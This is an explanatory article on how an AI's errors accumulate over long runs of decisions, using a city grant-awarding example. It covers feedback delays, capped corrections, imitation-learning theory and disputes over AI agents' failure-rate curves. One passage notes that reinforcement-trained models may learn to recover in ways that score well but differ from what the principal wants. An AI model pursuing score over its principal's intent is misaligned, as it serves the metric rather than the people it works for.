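In *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, Matsunaga (1999) gives the stability condition in an equivalent form with a cosine. He credits the result to S. A. Kuruklis and to Levin and May (1976), whose *A note on difference-delay equations* appeared in a population biology journal. Delays arise in that field because births and deaths often take time to respond to overcrowding.

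| Delay in awards (d) | Correction is stable if k is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.15 |
| 100 | about 0.016 |

These limits only keep swings from growing. To make the error fall without overshooting, an auditor must stay well below them, at no more than 0.25 for a delay of one award and about 0.035 for a delay of ten.

For long delays, the limit means that the corrections the auditor orders before she sees the effect of the first one must add up to less than about 157% of the error (the exact figure is π/2). If the AI makes 1,000 awards a day and an audit takes a week, she can safely remove up to about 22% of the error per day. If the AI were ten times as fast, this daily limit would stay the same, but the AI would make 70,000 awards instead of 7,000 before her first correction arrived.

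The results so far assume that errors carry over without growing. If errors grow by themselves, correction must be strong enough to overcome the growth but weak enough to avoid the swings, and a long delay can make it impossible to do both. With a delay of ten awards, no proportional correction can contain an error that would otherwise grow by 10% or more per award. Errors that fade by themselves are easier to control. If the share that carries over and the share that the auditor removes add up to less than 1, the system is stable whatever the delay.

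Matsunaga's own theorem covers two linked errors when the correction partly misses, so that fixing one error also affects the other. For example, trimming an overgenerous award may make the decision letter harder to understand. If the correction points 60° away from the error, the limit on its strength falls from 2 to 1 without a delay, and from 1 to about 0.35 with a delay of one award. At 90°, no strength of correction is stable.

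### When correction reaches its limit

Auditors can also correct only so much. They may have time to reverse only a certain number of decisions a day, or the council may cap how much they can change an award. Engineers call this saturation. Åström and Murray explain that when a system's correction reaches its limit, the system behaves as though the feedback loop were broken, because a larger error no longer brings a larger response.

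Suppose errors would grow by 5% per award if left alone, and the auditor removes 15% of the present error but never more than €500. For small errors the feedback factor is 1.05 − 0.15 = 0.9, so the process looks as stable as before. The cap takes effect once the error passes about €3,300. If we ignore the small bias, errors above €10,000 grow by more than the €500 the auditor can remove. An error of €9,000 shrinks to €8,950 at the next award, while one of €11,000 grows to €11,050 and keeps growing.

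A test with small errors would therefore show nothing wrong. The threshold of €10,000 is more than four times the standard deviation of €2,290, but correction weakens well before the threshold, so large errors are much more common than the standard deviation suggests. By a rough calculation, noise of €1,000 pushes the error past €10,000 in either direction after about a thousand awards on average. Raising the cap to €1,000 lengthens the average wait to about ten million awards, so the system's survival depends largely on spare capacity that the auditor hardly ever uses.

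Mathematicians call such systems locally stable. The set of starting points from which a system returns to its target is its region of attraction. In the city's case, this runs from −€10,000 to +€10,000. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) proves that capped feedback can also stabilize a far more complicated unstable system from any starting point inside a certain region.

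The prospects are better if errors don't grow by themselves. *Integral Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems Subject to Input Saturation* (Logemann, Ryan and Townley, 1998) proves that integral action still brings a stable system to its target even when the size of the correction is limited, provided that the correction is in the right direction and gentle enough, and that the target can be reached within the limit. The last condition fails if, for example, the AI adds €10 of bias to each award, errors carry over in full, and the auditor can remove at most €8 per award. The average error then grows by €2 per award indefinitely.

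Integral action can also create errors when the correction saturates. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control climbing a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. While the car is too slow, the controller's running total of past errors keeps rising. The car is back at the right speed 20 seconds after reaching the hill, but by then the total is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and takes about another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by holding the total down whenever the correction reaches its limit. A council that caps deductions but lets the auditor's running total climb could similarly keep cutting awards long after they are right.

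### When the feedback factor varies

The strength of feedback can vary. Suppose an error grows to 1.5 times its size when the auditors are busy and shrinks to 0.6 times its size when they are attentive, with both cases equally likely each time.

Each step multiplies the error by 1.05 on average, but a path with equal numbers of busy and attentive steps shrinks, because one of each multiplies the error by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, an initial error of €100 averages about €13,000, while the median is about 50 cents. Only around 14% of paths end above €100, and about 1% end above the average. That 1% contains most of the total error, and someone who followed a few dozen paths might well see none of them.

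When every step also adds bias and noise, the error doesn't disappear even on a typical path. Kesten studied its long-run behavior in *Random Difference Equations and Renewal Theory for Products of Random Matrices*. The errors settle into a fixed distribution if the average logarithm of the feedback factor is below zero, which is the precise version of the rule that a typical path shrinks. But if the factor is sometimes above 1, that distribution generally has a power-law tail, as *Heavy Tails for an Alternative Stochastic Perpetuity Model* (2017) explains. The tail exponent α is the positive number for which the average of the feedback factor raised to α equals 1.

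| Feedback factor | Average factor | Average error | Standard deviation | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.9 | €100 | about €2,290 | no power law |
| 1.2 or 0.6 | 0.9 | €100 | about €3,160 | about 3.3 |
| 1.5 or 0.3 | 0.9 | €100 | infinite | about 1.5 |
| 1.5 or 0.6 | 1.05 | none exists | infinite | about 0.5 |

(In each pair the two values are equally likely, and bias and noise are €10 and €1,000 as before.)

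Three of these systems have the same average feedback factor and average error, but very different risks of extreme errors. An error ten times as large is about 2,000 times as rare when α is 3.3, but only about three times as rare when α is 0.5. Because the noise here has a finite variance, the extreme errors come entirely from runs of high feedback factors. Capping the award itself would therefore prevent them, but capping the AI's own mistakes would not.

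Kesten assumes that the feedback factor at each step is independent of the earlier ones, but in a real office, busy periods would tend to cluster. Roitershtein's *One-Dimensional Linear Recursions with Markov-Dependent Coefficients* shows that the power law also appears when the factors depend on one another through a Markov chain, in which the current state affects the probabilities of the next. An auditor who estimates a single value of *a* from a quiet month may therefore conclude that errors are bounded and still badly underestimate the largest ones.

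### Errors that cause further errors

Some errors are easier to count than to measure in euros. A wrong bank account number, for example, may lead to a failed payment, then a mistaken reminder, then a wrongly closed file. Kesten notes that his equation is closely related to branching processes, which describe how a population grows when each member produces a random number of offspring.

Suppose each error directly causes m further errors on average. One original error then leads to m errors in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and in total

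1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

provided that m is below 1. If m is 0.5, each original error results in two errors, counting itself. If m is 0.9 the figure is ten, and if m is 0.99 it is a hundred. At m = 1 or above the sum has no limit, although in practice the number of decisions sets one. The same series turned a €400 overpayment into €4,000, but counts have no sign, so nothing here can cancel.

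Chains again vary widely around the average. If the number of further errors that each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and m is 0.9, about 41% of errors cause no others. The average chain has ten errors, with a standard deviation of 30. Even when m is 1.1, which is above the threshold, about 82% of chains die out by themselves. A city that investigated a handful of errors and found that each had stopped quickly would therefore learn little about whether m is above or below 1.

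When some kinds of error cause more further errors than others, m is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of average follow-on errors. Suppose each wrong address leads on average to two wrong letters, and each wrong letter to 0.4 wrong addresses. The largest eigenvalue is √0.8, or about 0.89, which is below 1, so the chains are finite even though each wrong address directly causes more than one error. A wrong address produces an average of 15 errors in all, counting itself, and a wrong letter produces seven, so an auditor who can check only one of them does better to check addresses.

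If reviewers catch a share c of errors before those errors cause others, m falls to m(1 − c), which is below 1 when c exceeds 1 − 1/m. Reviewers need to catch more than a third of errors when m is 1.5, and more than two thirds when m is 3. Modest checking is most valuable when m is just below 1. If m is 0.95, each original error leads to 20 in total, and catching only a tenth of errors reduces this to about seven.

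## What learning theory proves about errors over a long run of decisions

The feedback factor is an input to the models so far. For an AI that learned by copying someone, we can instead use learning theory to derive how errors build up, based on what the AI saw in training. The relevant field is imitation learning, in which researchers train a policy on records of an expert's decisions and then let it act alone.

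A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each situation. The expert is whoever supplied the examples, and the horizon T is the number of decisions in one run. The error rate ε is the share of decisions in which the policy departs from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's decisions lead to. For the city, the expert could be the council, a run could be a budget year, and the situation would include the application and the money left.

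Most of the problem comes from measuring ε on the council's own records. The council never let the grant budget run out by March, so those records contain no example of what to do when that happens. An AI that overspends in January will face that situation, and we can't tell from a low ε how well it will cope.

### The square law

In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later step. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is at most εt. Adding these chances over all T steps gives ε(1 + 2 + … + T), so the expected number of bad steps is at most about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 500.

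This overestimates the damage, because it counts runs with several mistakes more than once. If mistakes are independent, the exact chance that step t is bad is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the expected number of bad steps is about 368. If the policy can recover from each mistake immediately, the expected number is εT, or 1.

| Steps (T) | Bound εT²/2 | Exact, if one mistake spoils the rest | If recovery is immediate |
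|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | about 9,000 | 10 |

(All rows use ε = 0.001.)

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. In the version given in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy with error rate ε incurs a total penalty over T steps at most T²ε higher than the expert's, provided that the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1. The paper also cites cases in which the penalty does grow this way. In one, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. If it errs once in a thousand predictions when given the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when it has to rely on its own output.

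The last row of the table shows where the square law stops holding. Once T is well past 1/ε, most runs have already gone wrong, and each further step adds about one more bad step. The law therefore describes how quickly runs go from mostly fine to mostly spoiled, and does not extend to a million decisions.

The square law is relevant when later decisions build on earlier ones, as when a coding agent misreads a data format at the start and then writes fifty functions that depend on it. It doesn't apply to grants that the AI decides separately, where the expected number of wrong awards is εT.

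### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts by itself, and the expert says what the right decision would have been in each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these answers to its training data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the cycle. Eventually the learner has a low error rate in its own situations as well as in the expert's.

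To prove that this makes the cost linear, suppose the learner makes the first t decisions of a run and the expert makes the rest. Raising t by one gives the learner one more decision. This changes the cost only if the learner departs from the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and it then adds at most some amount u. Raising t from 0, where the expert makes every decision, to T, where the learner does, therefore adds at most uTε to the cost.

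The number u measures recoverability. It is the largest extra cost that one wrong decision can cause if the expert makes every decision afterwards. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra cost over the whole run is at most u, so it is at most 5 if the expert needs the equivalent of five bad steps to recover from a mistake. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole run even when the expert takes over, u is about 1,000 and the guarantee is useless. DAgger teaches the learner to recover only where recovery is possible, so it doesn't help after an irreversible outcome such as the closure of a theatre group.

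The theorem also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and its ε is the error rate of the best available policy across all the situations the learner has visited, which may be higher than the rate on the expert's runs. In practice, fewer rounds seem to be enough. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), three rounds were enough, and most of the gain came from the first. With the same number of labelled examples (26,373), success rose from 66.7% to 87.8% when the labels covered the learner's own situations. Four times as many labels on the teacher's runs raised it only to 78.8%.

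Experts may find it hard to supply such labels. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constantly switching control between the policy and a human makes the system oscillate, so people struggle to give useful corrections. Some variants ask the expert only when the model is uncertain, and others let the expert decide when to take over.

Asking the expert also doesn't help if mistakes are permanent. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that, in the worst case, every algorithm has a loss that grows with T squared if the learner doesn't know how its decisions change later situations, even if it can query the expert. If it does know, it can plan its way back after a mistake, and the loss grows with T to the power of 1.5. For 1,000 decisions, this growth factor is about 32 times smaller.

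### When the penalty for a long horizon disappears

These results seemed to show that learning from records alone is bound to work badly for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it often isn't. Their learner receives n complete runs by the expert. From a set of candidate policies, it picks the one that makes the expert's recorded decisions most probable, which is also how language models learn to predict text. If the assumptions below hold, then with probability 1 − δ its expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

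8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon doesn't appear. If all that matters is one outcome at the end, the bound is the same for ten decisions as for ten thousand. If every decision earns its own reward, R grows in proportion to T and so does the bound. Even this is as good as DAgger's linear result, and the learner never has to ask the expert anything.

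The proof replaces the error rate per step with the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until their first disagreement they face the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever one is acting. The unfamiliar situations that follow can't cause a total loss of more than R, however many there are.

This is consistent with the square law, which starts from a fixed error rate. An AI that independently gets one decision in 1,000 wrong has a 63% chance of departing from the expert at some point in 1,000 decisions, and the new theorem doesn't make such a departure any less harmful. Foster and colleagues show that reducing this chance to 1%, for example, need not take more demonstration runs for a long task than for a short one. For 1,000 decisions, however, a 1% chance means an error rate of about one in 100,000.

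The theorem assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and that the expert always makes the same decision in the same situation. For the result not to depend on the horizon, the learner must also use much the same rule at every step, so that a longer run provides more evidence about that rule. If even the best candidate departs from the expert at some fixed rate, standard methods can again suffer a loss proportional to that rate times RT. If the expert's decisions vary in the same situation and every decision earns a reward, the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations, even if it can query the expert.

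Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as experts and gave the learner the same architecture, which guarantees that the first assumption holds. Longer runs didn't noticeably increase the shortfall in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. The bracket task is the most similar to writing code or text, so the walking results may be a poor guide to what language models do.

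The formula can also require more demonstrations than are available. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, it takes about 14,000 complete runs to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of R. Bounds like this usually overstate the number needed, but if each run is a budget year, no council has close to enough records.

### Decisions on a continuous scale

The square law and the horizon-free result both depend on the learner matching the expert's decision exactly most of the time. This is possible when the learner approves or refuses a grant, or when a language model picks its next token (a piece of text) from a fixed list. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the learner can't expect to match it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe a simple case in which a learner with n examples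 can get within about 1/n of the expert's number but never matches it exactly. Its ε is therefore 1, which makes the earlier bounds useless.

The error can provably grow much faster when decisions are continuous than when they are discrete. With discrete decisions, growth is at most polynomial in T, as in the square law. With continuous ones it can be exponential, even in systems where deviations die out both on their own and when the expert is in charge (the feedback factor is below 1 in both cases). The result assumes that the learner sees only the expert's runs and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. It also assumes that the learner's policy is smooth and has no memory, and that any randomness in it is the same in every situation. Under these conditions, for some such systems, the learner's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times its error in training,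 until it reaches a ceiling. A factor of 1.05 per step doubles the error about every 14 steps and multiplies it by about 130 after 100.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's demonstrations. Deviations come in two kinds, A and B, and the demonstrations include only kind B. The learner must still respond to kind A, and a smooth policy responds to small deviations roughly in proportion to their size, with some factor r. In one version, each step multiplies a deviation of kind A by 1.4 + r in the first system and by r − 0.9 in the second. These two numbers are 2.3 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever r the learner chooses, the error grows in at least one of the two systems.

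Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In the first, the link between the two kinds of deviation normally keeps kind A under control, but copying the expert's response to kind B cuts that link. A learner that copies only this half of the expert's behavior therefore does worse than one that copies none of it. In simulations of a system of this type, the learned policy performed worse when it controlled the system as its error on held-out expert data fell, and even random inputs eventually did better than all the learned policies.

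If the system is unstable without the expert and has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid a worst-case error that grows in proportion to 2ᵀ until it reaches its ceiling.

Language models choose tokens, so the milder results for discrete choices formally apply to them. But tokens can spell out an amount of money. Suppose the council would award €5,000 and the AI awards €4,990. Counting such differences as mistakes pushes the error rate ε towards 1, while ignoring them leaves small errors that can still compound if later awards depend on earlier ones. If the council awards only whole thousands, the AI can match it exactly, which is an argument for giving an AI a short list of options where small differences don't matter.

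### Committing to several actions, and practising on disturbed situations

Robotics researchers often have a policy choose a block of several actions and carry them all out before observing again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analyse how much this can help. In their model, a deviation carries over in full at each step, and the policy may react to it with an action error of the same size. The deviation can therefore double at every step, growing by a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps. If the policy instead commits to k actions at a time, all k errors depend on the deviation at the start of the block. Each error adds at most that amount, so the deviation grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per block, or (k + 1)^(T/k) in total. Over 20 steps, committing to ten actions at a time reduces the worst-case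 growth from a factor of about a million to 121.

A policy that chooses a new action at every step but always acts on an observation from k steps ago has the same bound. Delay can help this learner, even though it caused swings in the auditor's corrections, because the auditor knew the right response to an error and the learner has never practised responding to its own. Older observations contain less of the learner's accumulated error, so they look more like the expert's records. On 90 simulated tasks, policies that acted one step at a time succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for blocks and 94.0% for delayed observations. On a difficult tool-hanging task, the figures were 28.0% for single steps, 75.2% for blocks and 51.6% for delayed observations, so delay explains only part of the benefit of blocks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the rest to averaging, because a policy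 that acts in blocks in effect combines predictions from several delays.

The city could do something similar by setting all of a quarter's awards from the accounts as they stood at the start of the quarter. One overpayment then couldn't influence the next, but the city also couldn't respond to anything else that changed during the quarter.

Committing to a block is safe only if errors don't grow much while nobody is looking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, assume that they die out by themselves. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked this on twelve simulated robot tasks by nudging a single action and tracking the deviation. Most of the results were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than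 shrinkage, and letting the policy choose afresh at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. On three of the tasks, the median deviation grew by between 0.9% and 1.7% per step, which corresponds to a feedback factor slightly above 1. (This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also found that growth is fastest at the start, so short measurements exaggerate it.)

Goyal concludes that developers should train policies explicitly on disturbed situations. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. If the expert's actions are randomly disturbed in some demonstrations, the records show how the expert handles deviations that would otherwise never occur. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain copying avoids exponential growth in errors when the expert's runs are varied enough and the expert keeps the system stable. For the city, this would mean asking the council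 in advance what it would do if the budget were nearly gone by March.

The effect of an AI's errors also depends on the system around it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that a robot's risk of failure depends on the controller that carries out the policy's actions, and that ranking controllers by error on held-out data can give the wrong order. Similarly, two cities could buy the same AI and get different results because one of them bases next year's awards on this year's.

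### A principal in place of the expert

For delegated decisions, the right expert would be the principal's considered judgement, which is rarely recorded. The city has only its officials' past awards, which are noisy and so violate the assumption that the expert is consistent. A system that copied the officials perfectly would have an ε of zero but would still inherit any bias they shared.

Querying the principal is more realistic than it sounds, because DAgger needs answers only for training, so the council wouldn't have to approve each award before it goes out. If the robotics result carries over, a few hundred answers about cases that arose from the AI's own decisions would be more useful than the same number about old files. But the council would have to think carefully about each answer, because quick answers from a busy official would bring back the noise and bias of the old records.

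Many current AI models also differ from the learners in these theorems because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a score for the result. This gives the model practice in situations created by its own mistakes, which demonstrations don't provide. The proofs that errors grow exponentially when a model learns from demonstrations alone therefore don't apply directly. However, the model learns to recover in ways that earn a high score, which may not be what the principal wants.

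The AI can also stop and hand the decision back. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a theory of learners that can abstain partway through a run when conditions differ from those in training. Such an AI would refer the city's empty budget in March to the council instead of improvising. Abstaining protects against errors in unfamiliar situations, but not in familiar ones that the AI has always handled wrongly. An application containing the phrase the AI misreads looks like thousands of others, so the AI would have no reason to stop.

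## How to tell the patterns apart in data

The models so far start from a known bias, noise level and feedback factor. A city that has just bought an AI knows none of these and has to estimate them from records. The most useful records give the signed error at every step of many runs. The best-known data on the failure rates of AI agents show only whether each run passed or failed, and researchers disagree about what to conclude from them.

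### Comparing many runs

Suppose the city has the AI process the same 1,000 applications in a hundred runs, and the council says what each award should have been. At each step, an analyst calculates the average error across the runs and the spread, which is the standard deviation between runs. She plots both against the number of awards on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

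On these axes, anything that grows as a power of the number of steps forms a straight line whose slope is the power. A slope of 1 in the average suggests constant bias, where ten times as many awards multiply the error by ten. A slope of ½ in the spread suggests a random walk, where ten times as many awards multiply the spread by about 3.2. A flat line suggests mean reversion, and a line that bends upward suggests runaway growth.

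With noise of €1,000 per award, the equation gives these spreads:

| Feedback factor (a) | After 10 awards | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | €2,150 | €2,290 | €2,290 |
| 0.99 | €3,030 | €6,600 | €7,090 |
| 1 | €3,160 | €10,000 | €31,600 |
| 1.01 | €3,310 | €17,700 | €148 million |

After ten awards, the last three rows are almost the same. A spread estimated from R runs typically has a relative error of about 1/√(2R), so telling 0.99 from 1 at that point would take about a thousand runs. After 100 awards, fifty runs are enough. Lengthening the runs therefore helps much more than adding runs when measuring feedback. For measuring bias in independent awards, only the total number of awards matters, so the 40,000 or so needed to detect a bias of €10 can come from 40 runs of 1,000 awards or 400 runs of 100.

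The analyst also needs to know what she is plotting. On a log-log plot, the spread of a running total of independent awards rises with a slope of ½, even though no award affects another. If each run uses a different AI model, each model's bias adds up within its own run, so the spread can rise with a slope of 1 while the average stays near zero.

A few disastrous runs can distort both lines. If nine runs end close to the right total and the tenth is €100,000 over, the average error is about €10,000, which isn't close to the error in any run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, describes similar results from a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. Plotting each run separately as well makes such failures visible.

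### Testing for a pull towards a fixed level

Often there is only one history to study. The analyst can then compare the error at each step with how much it changes next. Subtracting x(t) from both sides of the usual equation gives

x(t+1) − x(t) = −k·x(t) + b + e(t)

so a straight line fitted to the changes has a slope of −k and crosses zero error at b. For example, if errors of +€1,000 fall by €90 on average and errors of −€1,000 rise by €110, the slope is −0.1 and the bias is €10. A negative slope suggests a restoring pull, a slope of zero a random walk, and a positive slope runaway growth.

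Short series tend to give a negative slope even for a random walk. Suppose an error starts at zero and moves twice, each time up or down €1,000 at random. If both moves go the same way, the two changes are equal and the slope is 0. If the error goes up and then down, it rises €1,000 from a level of zero and then falls €1,000 from a level of €1,000, so the slope is −2. Going down and then up also gives −2. The two slopes are equally likely, so the average is −1, although nothing is pulling the error back.

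This happens because a rise from a low level to a high one counts as the change that follows the low level, so the fitted line associates low levels with rises. The effect weakens slowly as the series gets longer. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) cites an approximate formula for the bias in the estimated feedback factor, −(1 + 3a)/n, where n is the number of observations. With a close to 1 and ten observations, the bias is about −0.4, so an error that hardly fades would seem to lose about 40% of its size at every step. The formula is rough for such short series, but even with 100 observations it gives −0.04, which is enough to make a random walk look stable.

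*A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) tested several estimation methods on simulated series and found that all of them performed poorly with ten observations. It also gives a formula for the case where the long-run average is known to be zero. The estimate's bias is then only −2a/n, or about −0.2 for ten observations. The city could halve the distortion by assuming that its AI has no bias, but whether the AI is biased is one of the things it wants to find out.

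Sørbye and colleagues instead simulated very many series and worked out which true values typically lie behind each estimate. With 15 observations, their correction turns estimates above 0.5 into values of almost 1, so an auditor who seems to halve the error each time may be removing very little of it. The correction removes most of the bias but makes the estimates more variable, and with 15 observations their typical overall error rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29.

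Pooling many short runs doesn't remove the distortion if the analyst measures each run from its own average. *A Unified Approach on the Local Power of Panel Unit Root Tests* (2017) corrects a pooled slope of this kind by adding 3/T, where T is the number of steps. For random walks of ten steps, the uncorrected slope would be about −0.3 however many runs were pooled, and adding runs would only make it look more certain. It is better to compare runs with one another at the same step. Among a hundred random walks that have each reached the tenth award, those with the highest errors are no more likely than the others to fall next. If the runs have different biases, however, this comparison is distorted in the opposite direction, because the runs with the highest errors also keep rising fastest.

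For a single series, the standard test is Dickey–Fuller, which compares the slope with the slopes that true random walks produce. In ordinary regression, an estimate 1.96 standard errors below zero counts as significant. In lecture notes for an MIT course, Anna Mikusheva gives the equivalent threshold for random walks as 3.12 standard errors if the fitted line includes a constant, and 3.66 if it also includes a trend. An analyst who used the ordinary threshold would report a restoring pull far too often.

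Simulation can also show what the data would look like without a pull. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* examines whether a bird population grows more slowly when there are more birds. The slope of growth against population size was −0.22, but even without a pull, simulated populations had an average slope of −0.11. The probability that the real slope was more negative than the simulated one was 0.87, which the study treats as some evidence of a weak pull.

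Measurement errors also create a false pull. Suppose the AI always overpays by €400, but the auditor's readings vary randomly around that figure. A high reading is usually followed by a lower one, and over a long series the slope is about −1, even though nobody has corrected anything. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* warns of this effect in counts of shellfish. It describes one remedy, which is to fit a model without any pull and estimate how large the measurement error would have to be to explain the data. If the answer is implausibly large, the pull is probably real.

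### How differences between tasks mislead

When the records show only whether and when a run failed, analysts usually estimate the hazard rate, or the risk of failing next. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. After an hour, about 90% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, compared with 37% of those on hard tasks, so the average hazard among the surviving runs is about 0.36. After five hours, almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average is 0.11.

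No task has become safer. On a hard task, an agent that has worked for five hours has about a 63% chance of failing in the sixth, the same as in the first. Someone who looked only at the pooled hazard might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more reliable and needed less supervision.

### The dispute over agents' failure rates

In the simplest model of an agent's failures, each step fails independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

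The main data for testing this come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines the length of a task as the time human professionals take to do it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant hazard per minute of human time fits these data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Under this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

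The model also predicts success rates at other task lengths. Because 0.8³ is about 0.5, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human results did not fit the prediction. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might mix people of different ability.

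Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is higher and falls if it is lower. Hamilton found values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Taken literally, a κ of 0.6 means the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour, and a κ of 0.37 means it is 23%. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

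In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. A curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. However, a footnote in his earlier paper had described how tasks of different difficulty could produce this result even if each task had a constant hazard rate.

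The task length at which an agent is highly reliable depends heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With a κ of 0.6, that limit falls to about 31 seconds. Ord finds that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as Hamilton's, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. We can't tell from the data which of these two curves is right, because METR's fitted better for seven of the language models and Hamilton's for the other seven. Hamilton estimates that it would take upwards of 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks to tell the two apart at very low failure rates.

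### Running the same task more than once

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that even perfect data of this kind could not show how the hazard changes within a task. Each of METR's tasks has a single length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type, up to a certain steepness, can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but the tasks differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models, even though no task's hazard was falling.

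Zhao proposes running each task at least twice, because two runs of the same task face the same difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent has a 64% chance of completing a one-hour task in one run and a 48% chance of completing it in both of two runs. If two-hour tasks have the same mix of easy and hard, the agent also has a 48% chance of completing a two-hour task in one run. The chances of two one-hour successes and one two-hour success are always equal when each task's hazard is constant, because the total risk is the same. Comparing them therefore correctly identifies constant hazards here, even though the pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.11.

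If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so a single long run must last more than twice as long as a short run to be as risky as two short runs. If the hazard rises, less than twice as long is enough. Zhao measures the ratio of the long run's length to the short run's in doublings. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, a value above 1 a falling hazard, and a value below 1 a rising one.

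Zhao used METR's two public releases of individual runs, an earlier one with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and a later one with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Zhao estimated a value, with a 95% confidence interval, for each model with enough repeated runs. No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. Many intervals for the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) lay entirely below 1.

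| Runs compared | Earlier release: leading models entirely below 1 | Later release: leading models entirely below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on the same task | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against faults shared by runs that start together, such as a broken server. These runs may fail together, and the extra agreement would make hazards seem to rise. The third row is the most worrying, because the finding disappears in the later release when Zhao leaves out tasks whose human times METR only estimated.

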